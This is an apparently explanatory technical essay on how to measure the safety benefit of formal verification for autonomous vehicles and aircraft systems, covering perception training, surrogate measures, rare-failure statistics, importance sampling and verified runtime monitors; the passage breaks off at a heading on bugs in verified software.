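A perception system can make many errors that never affect safety and a few that cause a collision. If a camera misses a distant aircraft, the system still has time to detect it later. If a collision is already unavoidable, detecting the aircraft makes no difference. A missed detection matters most when there is just enough time to turn or climb away.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, used this idea to train a camera system that detects other aircraft. They first calculated how much a missed detection would increase the risk in each situation:

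weight of a situation = risk with the worst perception error − risk with no error

They then tried two changes to the training. One added a penalty for risky errors, and the other used more images from high-weight situations. The training set stayed at 10,000 images. They tested each detector in 1,000 simulated encounters, with three training runs per method.

| Training method | Aircraft detected (recall) | Detections that were correct (precision) | Near mid-air collisions compared with the baseline |
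|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38% | 78% | – |
| Risk penalty | 37% | 82% | Slightly fewer |
| Images from risky situations | 39% | 77% | 33% fewer |
| Both | 39% | 79% | 37% fewer |

Recall barely changed, and the differences were within the variation between training runs. Comparing the detectors by recall would have suggested that they were equally good, although one combination had 37% fewer near mid-air collisions. The researchers also checked precision, because a detector that reports aircraft more readily can avoid more collisions while raising more false alarms. Precision stayed about the same, so readier reporting did not explain the improvement.

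The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Corso and colleagues also trained a system to estimate a pendulum's angle from images so that a controller can keep it upright. If the pendulum leans to one side, overestimating the lean still makes the controller push it back, but underestimating it by the same amount can make the controller do nothing while the pendulum falls. Training with a penalty for risky errors kept the pendulum up for an average of 492 out of 500 time steps, compared with 234 for ordinary training. The penalty worked less well when it gave too much weight to the worst possible outcomes. This is probably because training then treats a fall as likely whatever the estimate, so the penalty does little to favor accurate estimates.

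The aircraft experiment used nearly head-on encounters in which both aircraft flew straight until one of them reacted. Every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision without a response, so the experiment could measure only unresolved collisions. EUROCONTROL included encounters with a wide range of vertical separations so its simulations could also detect induced collisions. Corso and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees safety, and they recommend further testing before anyone uses such a system.

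Another approach calculates the system's risk from measured perception errors. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues apply it to TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. These percentages alone don't show how often the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline, because the controller may correct one mistake before the network makes another.

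For each lighting condition, the researchers record how often the network gives each estimate when the aircraft is in each true position. They combine these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion to get the probability of moving from any position to any other in one step. Repeating the calculation gives the probability of an error over a longer stretch. If a bright stretch comes before a dark one, the total is

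P(error) = P(error in the bright stretch) + Σ P(reaching the dark stretch in position s) × P(error in the dark stretch, starting from s)

where the sum covers every position s that is not already an error. The method can handle very large networks because it uses only their inputs and outputs. However, it assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the lighting and the current position. If a shadow confuses the network for ten images in a row, the calculation treats these as ten separate mistakes, and it may underestimate the chance that they all happen together. The images also have to represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

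### Surrogate measures

Accidents are often too rare to count, so researchers use surrogate measures, such as near misses. For cars, a common one is time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 40 metres behind one travelling at 20, its time to collision is 4 seconds. Researchers can count how often this time falls below a chosen limit.

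Time to collision reaches zero in every rear-end crash, but a car with a long time to collision can still be unsafe. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing. If the car in front brakes hard, the car behind has almost no time to react.

Air traffic control has a similar problem. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a "loss of separation" occurs when two aircraft come closer than that. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from an industry body for air traffic service providers, notes that some losses of separation carry relatively little risk, and that an encounter may be dangerous even if no loss of separation occurs.

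Comparing two controllers by near misses works only if near misses are equally likely to become accidents with both:

accidents = near misses × probability that a near miss becomes an accident

Suppose a verified controller has 40 near misses, of which one in ten becomes an accident, and an unverified controller has 100, of which one in fifty does. The risk ratio for near misses is 0.4, but the verified controller has 4 accidents and the unverified one has 2. This could happen if verification prevents minor violations of a minimum gap but not the failures that lead to crashes. Showing that a surrogate such as near misses predicts accidents therefore requires accident records, ideally from both verified and unverified systems.

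In the simulations in EUROCONTROL's study, ACAS Xa had a lower collision risk than TCAS, although it told pilots to take avoiding action in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. Using that percentage as a surrogate for safety would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order. In the encounters where ACAS Xa gave no instruction, the aircraft were approaching each other very slowly, and the researchers found that the missing instructions did not reduce safety.

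Definitions also differ between studies. Corso and colleagues count a near mid-air collision when aircraft come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally (about 164 and 328 feet). The usual limits are 100 and 500 feet, so the study's counts can't be compared directly with those for TCAS. Near mid-air collisions are a surrogate for actual collisions, because most of them are not collisions.

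### The costs of a safer score

A vehicle that never moves gets the best score on a metric that counts only violations. The next table compares three hypothetical cars whose owners want to travel for a million hours. When a car will not drive itself, a person drives instead and has 20 collisions per million hours.

| Car | Hours it drives | Its collisions | Collisions when a person drives | Total |
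|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every trip | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuses 40% of the driving | 600,000 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The car that never moves has the fewest collisions of its own but the highest total once the trips people drive themselves are included. Dividing by hours driven does not solve the problem. The car that refuses 40% of the driving has 6.7 collisions per million hours, compared with 10 for the car that accepts every trip, but its owners are worse off because the car that accepts every trip has the lower rate across all requested travel. If the refused trips are harder than average, people may have more than 20 collisions per million hours on them, which would raise the total further. If people stay at home instead, there are fewer collisions, but the benchmark should report the lost trips.

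A requirement can also demand that the system perform its task. In a simulated car race, Watson and colleagues count an error when the car hits the edge of the track or takes too long to complete a section, so a stationary car fails.

Lost performance is often harder to notice than a refused trip. A verified controller may drive more slowly, brake more sharply or use more fuel. ACAS Xa more often made aircraft deviate vertically by more than 300 feet, which could occasionally trigger an alert on another aircraft nearby.

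False alarms can be a nuisance and a danger. In Corso and colleagues' simulation, false alarms make the aircraft less efficient but do not affect the risk of collision. This assumption is reasonable for an aircraft that responds automatically to a single intruder. But EUROCONTROL warns that human pilots may come to ignore frequent false alerts, and when one pilot ignores TCAS, its risk ratio rises from 1.59% to 9.61%. ACAS Xa reduced the number of instructions to pilots by about 60%, but its risk ratio does not reflect this benefit if the simulated pilots always obey.

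ACAS X balances safety against alerts by assigning penalties to collisions and alerts. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, explain that its designers first optimised the system to increase safety and reduce alerts, then tuned it to be acceptable in operation. A designer has to choose such penalties, but if a benchmark used them to produce a single score, the winner could depend on the penalty for an alert. Benchmark organisers can avoid this by reporting collisions and false alarms separately. They can also adjust two systems to give the same number of false alarms and then compare their collisions.

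Engineering effort can vary widely between methods. Corso and colleagues' training runs took about 11 hours each on a single processor, and the risk penalty added little time. EUROCONTROL's safety evaluation needed about 140 million simulations and three months on cloud computers. For verification, the benchmark should also record the engineers' time, including work on specifications and failed proofs.

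The value of that effort depends on how widely people use the system. Suppose verifying the controller in the million-encounter example takes 3,000 extra hours of engineers' time. A fleet with two million encounters a year would have 120 fewer collisions in the first year, or one fewer for every 25 hours of that work. A fleet with 2,000 encounters a year would have one fewer collision in about eight years.

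## Estimating rare failures

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail in use. The rarer the failure, the more testing it takes to show how rare it is, and for fatal crashes the amount needed is impractical. Researchers can reduce it either by concentrating the tests on dangerous situations and correcting the estimate for that bias, or by calculating the probability of failure from a model.

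### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. If a car completes 3,000 trips without a crash, its true rate could still be as high as one crash in 1,000 trips.

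In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

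No real fleet will have a perfect record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed when some failures occur. The last row of the table assumes a test with 80% power, so it would detect a real improvement of 20% four times out of five.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
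| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If they were only 5% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 215 billion miles.

These figures assume that every mile carries the same independent risk, that test miles resemble ordinary driving, and that the car doesn't change during the test. Strictly speaking, a software update would restart the count. The last row also treats the human rate as known and fixed, but, as Kalra and Paddock point out, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The blog Driverless Future objects to counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, since one crash can kill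 several people. It lists 35,091 deaths and 32,166 fatal crashes, so counting crashes would raise the required distance by about 9%. Counting crashes would also fit the assumption of independence better.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates on the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy barely affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, but it matters for a car that is 90% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's formula would require only 70 million miles for such a car, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles.

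### Comparing two systems

Measuring the impact of verification means comparing two failure rates, and both are unknown. If each system runs on its own random sample of scenarios, the number of runs that each one needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power. For rates of 100 and 40 per million, as in the million-encounter example,

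n = 7.85 × 0.00014 ÷ 0.00006² ≈ 305,000

Each system needs about 305,000 runs. Over that many runs, the organisers would expect 31 collisions from one system and 12 from the other. If both collision rates were ten times lower, each system would need about 3 million runs.

That many runs are feasible in a fast simulator but not on the road. Suppose a verified car has a death rate 20% lower than an unverified one, and the unverified one is as safe as a human driver. Detecting this difference with the one-sided test that Kalra and Paddock used would require each car to drive about 25 billion miles, more than twice the distance needed for a comparison with a known human rate.

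Organisers can reduce the number of runs by giving both systems the same scenarios, with the same sensor noise and the same behaviour from other traffic. Scenarios in which both systems fail, or neither does, then say nothing about the difference between them. If b is the probability that only the unverified system fails and c the probability that only the verified one does, the number of scenarios needed is approximately

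n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) ÷ (b − c)²

If verification prevents 60 collisions per million scenarios (b) and causes none (c), 131,000 scenarios are enough. If it prevents 80 and causes 20, the net benefit is the same, but the comparison needs 218,000 scenarios. The reduction in scenarios is largest when the two systems mostly fail in the same situations, which is likely when developers have made one by repairing the other.

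### Importance sampling

Even 131,000 scenarios may be too many if each takes minutes to simulate, and most would be uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for this. It has four steps:

1. Write down p(x), the probability of each scenario x in real use. This is the scenario distribution.
2. Choose a second distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are more common.
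3. Draw n scenarios from q and run the system on each.
4. Give every failure the weight w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x), add up the weights, and divide by n.

Weighting each failure corrects for the test making some scenarios more common than they are in traffic. If a scenario is 500 times as common in the test, a failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure.

For example, suppose that the car ahead brakes hard on one trip in 1,000, and that the following car then crashes 4% of the time and never crashes otherwise. The true rate is 40 crashes per million trips, so a tester who simulated a million ordinary trips would see about 40 crashes. If the tester instead makes the car ahead brake on half of all trips, 2,000 trips contain 1,000 with hard braking and about 40 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

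40 × 0.002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.00004, or 40 per million

The tester gets the same answer, with about the same precision, from 500 times fewer trips.

This works only if q covers every way the system can fail. Suppose the car also crashes on one in 100,000 trips without hard braking, perhaps because of a shadow on the road. The true rate is now 50 crashes per million trips. The test includes only about 1,000 trips without hard braking, so it has a 99% chance of missing this fault and giving an estimate of about 40. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 1,040.

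The danger is greater in a comparison, because two controllers can fail in different situations. If the organisers choose q by studying only the unverified car's failures, the test may miss failures that the repairs introduced, and verification will look better than it is. They can guard against this by looking for failures of both cars before choosing q, and by drawing a reasonable share of the test cases from ordinary traffic.

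The estimate also depends on p. If drivers actually brake hard on one trip in 500, the crash rate in the first example is 80 per million, and running more simulations would not reveal the error in p.

### Stress testing and dense reinforcement learning

In a complicated system, it may not be obvious which scenarios are dangerous. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning to find them. At each moment in an aircraft simulation, the search chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise, a pilot's slow response or a turn by the other aircraft. It receives a high reward if the encounter ends in a failure, and a higher one if the disturbances were likely. Over many simulations, it learns to find the most probable sequences of disturbances that lead to a near mid-air collision.

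The paper applies this method to a prototype of ACAS X. A second version searches for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. Benchmark organisers could use it to look for collisions that occur only with the verified controller.

A list of failures does not show how often they happen. Suppose system A can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, while system B can fail in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. A search for the most likely failure would make B look ten times safer. But B's failures add up to 100 per million, so it fails 100 times as often as A. Counting the failures found doesn't give the rate either, because the count depends on how long the search runs and where it looks. To estimate a rate, the tester has to know how likely the search was to try each scenario and weight each failure accordingly.

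*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a learned search with such weights. The simulated cars around the car under test behave like ordinary traffic most of the time, but learn when a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, is most likely to cause a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost all driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from it. The researchers therefore made the training data "dense" by removing the uneventful moments and joining up the critical ones.

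The researchers tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, using augmented reality to add simulated vehicles around it. They report that the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speed-ups applied to the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the distance would fall to between 110,000 and 11 million miles. The accuracy of the result would still be limited by the model of ordinary traffic used to calculate the weights. A test designed to find crashes might also need a different search to find fatal ones, which are much rarer.

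### Calculating a probability from a model

Engineers can also calculate the probability of a failure from measured perception errors, as Watson and colleagues do for TaxiNet. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues had already done this with a single set of 11,108 images. The table shows how often the network gave each answer for the aircraft's heading, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the centreline's direction.

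| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as turned to side A | Estimated as turned to side B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Turned to side A | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Turned to side B | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft was pointing straight, the network was right 4,748 times out of 7,035 (67.5%). The researchers replaced the camera and the network with percentages like this one, a substitute called a probabilistic abstraction. They then used the verification tool PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft would ever be more than 8 metres from the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees.

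The probability of a rare failure can be estimated from the individual errors that lead to it, because those errors can be common enough to count. If an accident requires three independent errors in a row, each with a probability of 1%, its probability is one in a million. A few thousand images are enough to estimate the 1%. But if a single cause, such as glare, produces all three errors, the probability of an accident could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 times the estimate.

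The zero-failure problem also affects the zero in the table, on a smaller scale. In 2,101 images of an aircraft turned to side A, the network never estimated that it had turned to side B, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, the true probability could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that their estimates can differ from the true probabilities by any amount. They therefore use a second tool, FACT, to calculate a confidence interval for the whole system's failure probability from the number of images used for each estimate.

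More images narrow the interval, but they don't help if they are unrepresentative. In a presentation of the work, Păsăreanu suggested deliberately sampling from different groups of conditions to capture rare events. She described the method as an analysis of the average case, in which a system should at least be safe.

Watson and colleagues show how much variation an average can hide. They used separate abstractions for bright and dark images to calculate the worst-case probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps. An error again means going more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning by more than 35 degrees. They assumed the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting near the centreline and pointing straight.

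| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed images | Mixed images | 30.7% |

The last row uses one abstraction for all the images, as in the earlier study. Its 30.7% is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark.

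When nobody can predict the order of the conditions, Watson and colleagues use a bound. Suppose that every stretch has an error probability of at most ε whenever the aircraft's starting position meets some condition, and that the condition still holds at the end of any stretch without an error. Then the probability of an error over k stretches, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In bright light alone, the bound holds with ε = 1%, so the risk over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, the researchers could prove the bound only with ε = 30.6%, so the risk over five stretches is at most 84%. The bound can be well above the true risk, so a high bound does not prove that the system is dangerous.

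The researchers also applied the method to a simulated racing car that senses the track by LiDAR. The worst-case probability of an error was 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns and zero over four straights. A developer could use these results to decide which turns to work on, or to allow the car only on clockwise tracks. The method took about 80 seconds to summarise the two TaxiNet conditions, and the researchers could then combine the summaries into sequences of any length with little extra computation.

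All these probabilities depend on simplified models. The TaxiNet model divides the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and treats the network as equally accurate throughout a band. In the racing car model, the controller always knows which kind of track it is on. Because of these simplifications, Watson and colleagues advise caution about the high error probabilities, though they expect the trends to be useful. Benchmark organisers could check such a model by simulating TaxiNet in the dark, where errors are frequent enough to count directly.

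### QuantiVA

Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIVA*, treated the entire driving system as a black box. They tested Interfuser, which had ranked first on the leaderboard of the driving simulator CARLA, in five traffic scenarios, including a car braking ahead, a pedestrian crossing the road and a car running a red light. Four of the scenarios had versions at two locations, which made nine cases. They varied up to 12 settings in each case, eight of them related to weather. Interfuser always had to stay at least 0.2 metres from other road users.

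The method first runs about 1,000 simulations and trains a small neural network to predict the smallest distance in each. It then runs new simulations and records the largest prediction error. The case passes if a verification tool can prove that the predicted distance minus this error is at least 0.2 metres for every combination of settings. Because the proof covers only the small network, the result for Interfuser is statistical. If the case passes, we can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the combinations violate the requirement.

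The number of new simulations, K, has to satisfy

K ≥ (2 ÷ ε) × (ln(1 ÷ η) + 1)

where ε is the permitted share of violations (0.01) and η is the permitted chance that the conclusion is wrong (0.001). This gives 1,582 simulations. When the proof fails but none of the simulations violates the requirement, Li and colleagues give the case a weaker pass, which relies on the simulations alone.

Interfuser passed in five of the nine cases, two of them with a proof for the whole range of settings. Li and colleagues found violations in the other four. They then searched four of the five passing cases for violations, spending up to 14 days on each. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most dangerous scenarios found so far. It found no violations in three cases and 6 in 3,150 runs in the fourth, where Interfuser had to follow a pedestrian. Li and colleagues argue that because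 the algorithm looks for violations, the true share must be below 6 in 3,150, which agrees with the limit of 1%. This is plausible but not proven, since the search could have concentrated on one dangerous area and missed a larger one.

The small network also revealed faults that a count of collisions would miss, because its predictions were in some cases unusually poor when Interfuser was behaving erratically. Interfuser stopped in the middle of the road when it saw a distant red light, and once when it detected a red light that didn't exist. These stops kept it away from other road users, so it looked safer by the benchmark's requirement.

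The guarantee applies only to the simulator and the chosen range of settings. In the braking scenario, the car ahead travels at only 2 to 2.5 metres per second (7 to 9 kilometres per hour), so a pass isn't evidence of safe braking at motorway speeds. The 1% refers to combinations of settings drawn evenly from their ranges, so it isn't a rate for real traffic.

Random simulations could support the same statement about frequency without the proof. By the zero-failure bound, 688 random simulations without a violation would show, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of combinations violate the requirement. The small network is more useful for showing which settings are dangerous, such as clear weather in one of the pedestrian cases, where Interfuser drove less cautiously than in fog.

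A 1% limit is also too loose to measure the impact of verification when failures are rare. It allows 10,000 failures per million, so controllers with 100 and 40 collisions per million could both pass. To certify a limit of 40 per million, the formula requires about 395,000 simulations. Each random simulation took 2.3 minutes on average, so running that many one after another would take 21 months.

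## How much a proof adds to a safety claim

A correct proof rules out failure only while its assumptions hold. Verification can therefore prevent at most the accidents that happen under those assumptions, and this limit is easy to calculate from records that show which accidents did. A claim about a real system must also allow for the chance that the proof or its specification is wrong.

### The limit set by assumptions

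Every failure happens either while all the assumptions hold or while at least one does not, so

P(failure) = P(failure while the assumptions hold) + P(failure while an assumption is broken)

A correct proof reduces the first term to zero. If nothing else about the system changes, the second term stays the same. Suppose an unverified car has 100 accidents, 60 of them while the assumptions hold. The same car with a proof would still have the other 40, so its risk ratio would be 0.4.

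A proof whose assumptions nearly always hold can still fail to cover many accidents. If the assumptions hold for 99% of driving time, but accidents are 100 times as frequent in the remaining 1%, the proof can rule out at most about half of all accidents.

A comparison with a tested car would show a smaller benefit, because testing would have prevented some of the same 60 accidents. In practice, something else usually changes too. For example, retraining a controller to brake earlier may also make it better or worse at handling a faulty radar.

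*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) describes three assumptions behind typical proofs about vehicles: that the system knows where the relevant objects are, at least to within some error; that the designers know every action the vehicle and the others around it might take; and that the equations of motion predict the effects of those actions accurately enough.

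Their example is a car approaching a stop sign. It never passes the sign if it brakes fully whenever the following condition is false:

2b × distance ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Here v is the car's speed, b its braking, A its strongest acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. With a speed of 15 metres per second, braking of 6, acceleration of 2 and decisions every 0.1 seconds, the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 20.8 metres away. If it accelerates at exactly that distance and then brakes, it stops at the sign. But even though the proof is correct, the car stops almost 10 metres too late if a wet road reduces its braking to 4, and 5 metres too late if the camera places the sign 5 metres too far away.

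### A complex channel backed by a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how a proof about one simple part can support a claim about a whole system. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

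Multiplying the failure rates of two channels underestimates how often both fail if the same demands are difficult for both. Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and that each channel independently fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and both fail together on 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates would give 1 in 1,000,000, a hundredth of the actual rate.

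Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple channel can fail at all. They call a channel perfect if it would never fail in a critical way, however long it ran. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, because B always acts when A doesn't.
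2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so this fact says nothing about whether A will fail on a particular one. The two probabilities can therefore simply be multiplied.

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

A formal proof is evidence that pB is small. It doesn't make pB zero, because the specification may be wrong.

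### A learned controller with a verified monitor

In a system that uses machine learning, the learned part would be channel A. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any learned model for a real application could count as possibly perfect, because its failures are too easy to find. A simple run-time monitor could be channel B.

Suppose a learned cruise controller would cause 21 accidents per million hours on its own. One of them results from radar errors that would also mislead a monitor. Engineers add a monitor that brakes when the gap becomes too short. They prove that its code meets the specification, and judge that there is a 1% chance that it is still flawed. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for monitored systems has a separate term for shared causes:

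accident rate ≤ shared causes + controller's other accidents × probability that the monitor is imperfect

= 1 + 20 × 0.01 = 1.2 per million hours

Most of the remaining risk comes from the radar. If a better proof reduced the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the limit would fall only to 1.02. An independent second sensor could make a much larger difference.

The 0.2 accidents that the monitor contributes are an average over two possibilities, and no fleet would have that rate. There is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and prevents all 20 accidents, and a 1% chance that it is flawed, in which case it might prevent none. Every car in the fleet has the same monitor, so a flaw would affect all of them.

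The formula also requires the monitor to watch for the right danger. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as faulty data. But the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem.

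In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, because the requirements for a single component may be wrong.

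A monitor can also cause accidents by acting when it shouldn't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cruise monitor has a flaw that makes it brake needlessly once every 1,000 hours. On average, this risk adds 10 needless stops per million hours. If one in 20 of these stops causes a rear-end crash, they add 0.5 accidents per million hours, more than the 0.2 from dangers that the monitor misses.

### Uncertainty about both probabilities

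Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and doubts about one may go with doubts about the other. Suppose assessors think it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly:

| Developers' understanding | A's failures per 10,000 demands | Probability that B is imperfect | Limit on system failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Bad | 19 | 1.9% | 36.1 |
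| Average | 10 | 1% | 18.1 |

Multiplying the average for A by the average for B gives 10 failures per million, little more than half the correct average of 18.1.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such a link is a cause common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They propose a separate probability, C, that a common cause makes both channels certain to fail. If PA and PB are the assessors' average estimates without such a cause, then

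P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB, which gives about 2 failures per 100,000 demands. Half of this comes from C. Even if PA and PB were both 1 in 10,000, the failure rate would only fall to about 1 in 100,000, so a better proof of the simple channel would hardly help.

Another rule, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

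The probability of imperfection is the hardest number to justify. Random testing can support a value of PA down to about 1 in 10,000, but Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience in assessing PB. They interpret pB as the share of imperfect programs among all those the same development process might produce. A benchmark could provide some of the missing experience. If its organisers collected 300 monitors that teams had verified in the same way, and later found flaws in three, they could estimate pB at about 1%. Any undetected flaws would make this estimate too low.

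### Combining a proof with failure-free operation

Operating experience can strengthen the case for a proof. Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that a monitor is perfect, and that a flawed one would fail on a fraction p of demands. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' rule for updating a probability gives

P(perfect) = θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

If θ is 90% and p is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 demands without a failure reduce the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 0.5%. If p is one in a million, the same record leaves that probability almost unchanged. But a flaw that causes failures this rarely adds only about one failure per 10 million demands to the average failure rate.

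Conservative Bayesian methods don't require engineers to guess p. They assume whichever value makes the result worst. The probability that a flaw stays hidden for n demands and causes a failure on the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is always below 0.37/n. It follows that, whatever the value of p,

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ ((1 − θ) ÷ θ) × 0.37 ÷ n

The table shows how many failure-free demands are needed to bring this limit down to one in a million.

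| Initial belief that the monitor is perfect | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 370,000 |
| 90% | 41,000 |
| 99% | 3,700 |

Testing alone would need about 3 million demands under the zero-failure bound. This number is only roughly comparable with those in the table, because the bound is a 95% confidence limit and the table concerns an average probability. Raising the initial belief from 90% to 99% reduces the number of demands needed by more than 37,000, so engineers need good reasons for the higher belief. A failure during the assessment would invalidate the argument, because it would show that the monitor is imperfect.

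Engineers also can't use their confidence in a proof as the value of θ for a whole car. If they are certain that the proof is correct but also certain that the car will one day fail on a wet road, θ is zero. They can apply the method to driving that meets the proof's assumptions, but they have to estimate the failure rate for all other driving separately and add it.

### From proofs about single inputs to a failure rate

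Many proofs about neural networks cover only a small region around one input. To turn them into a failure rate, engineers can divide the operating domain into regions and use

failure rate ≤ Σ (probability of the region in use × highest possible error rate in the region)

Suppose a tool has proved that the network gives the right answer in regions that account for 70% of use, so the error rate there is zero. In regions that account for another 25%, tests show an error rate of at most 0.1%. Nobody has examined the remaining 5%, where the network could always be wrong, so the upper limit on the overall error rate is 5.025%. Proving the network right in all the tested regions would lower this limit only to 5%. Testing the unexamined regions and finding an error rate of at most 2% would lower it to 0.125%. Bensalem and colleagues propose building up statistical guarantees in a similar way, from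 single inputs to the whole model and then to the system.

Such a limit can be loose for image classifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) presents a tool that can certify that no small change to a given image would alter a network's answer. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 95.17% of the test images had both a correct answer and a certificate. If the test images are typical of those in use, small changes can cause errors on at most about 5% of images.

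For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the share was only 16.96%, so the limit is 83%. Attacks changed the network's answer for at least 33.4% of the photographs, so the tool's caution explains only part of the high limit. Both limits are also worst cases, since they count an image as a failure if any small change could cause an error. Such changes might be rare in ordinary use.

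### Bugs in verified software

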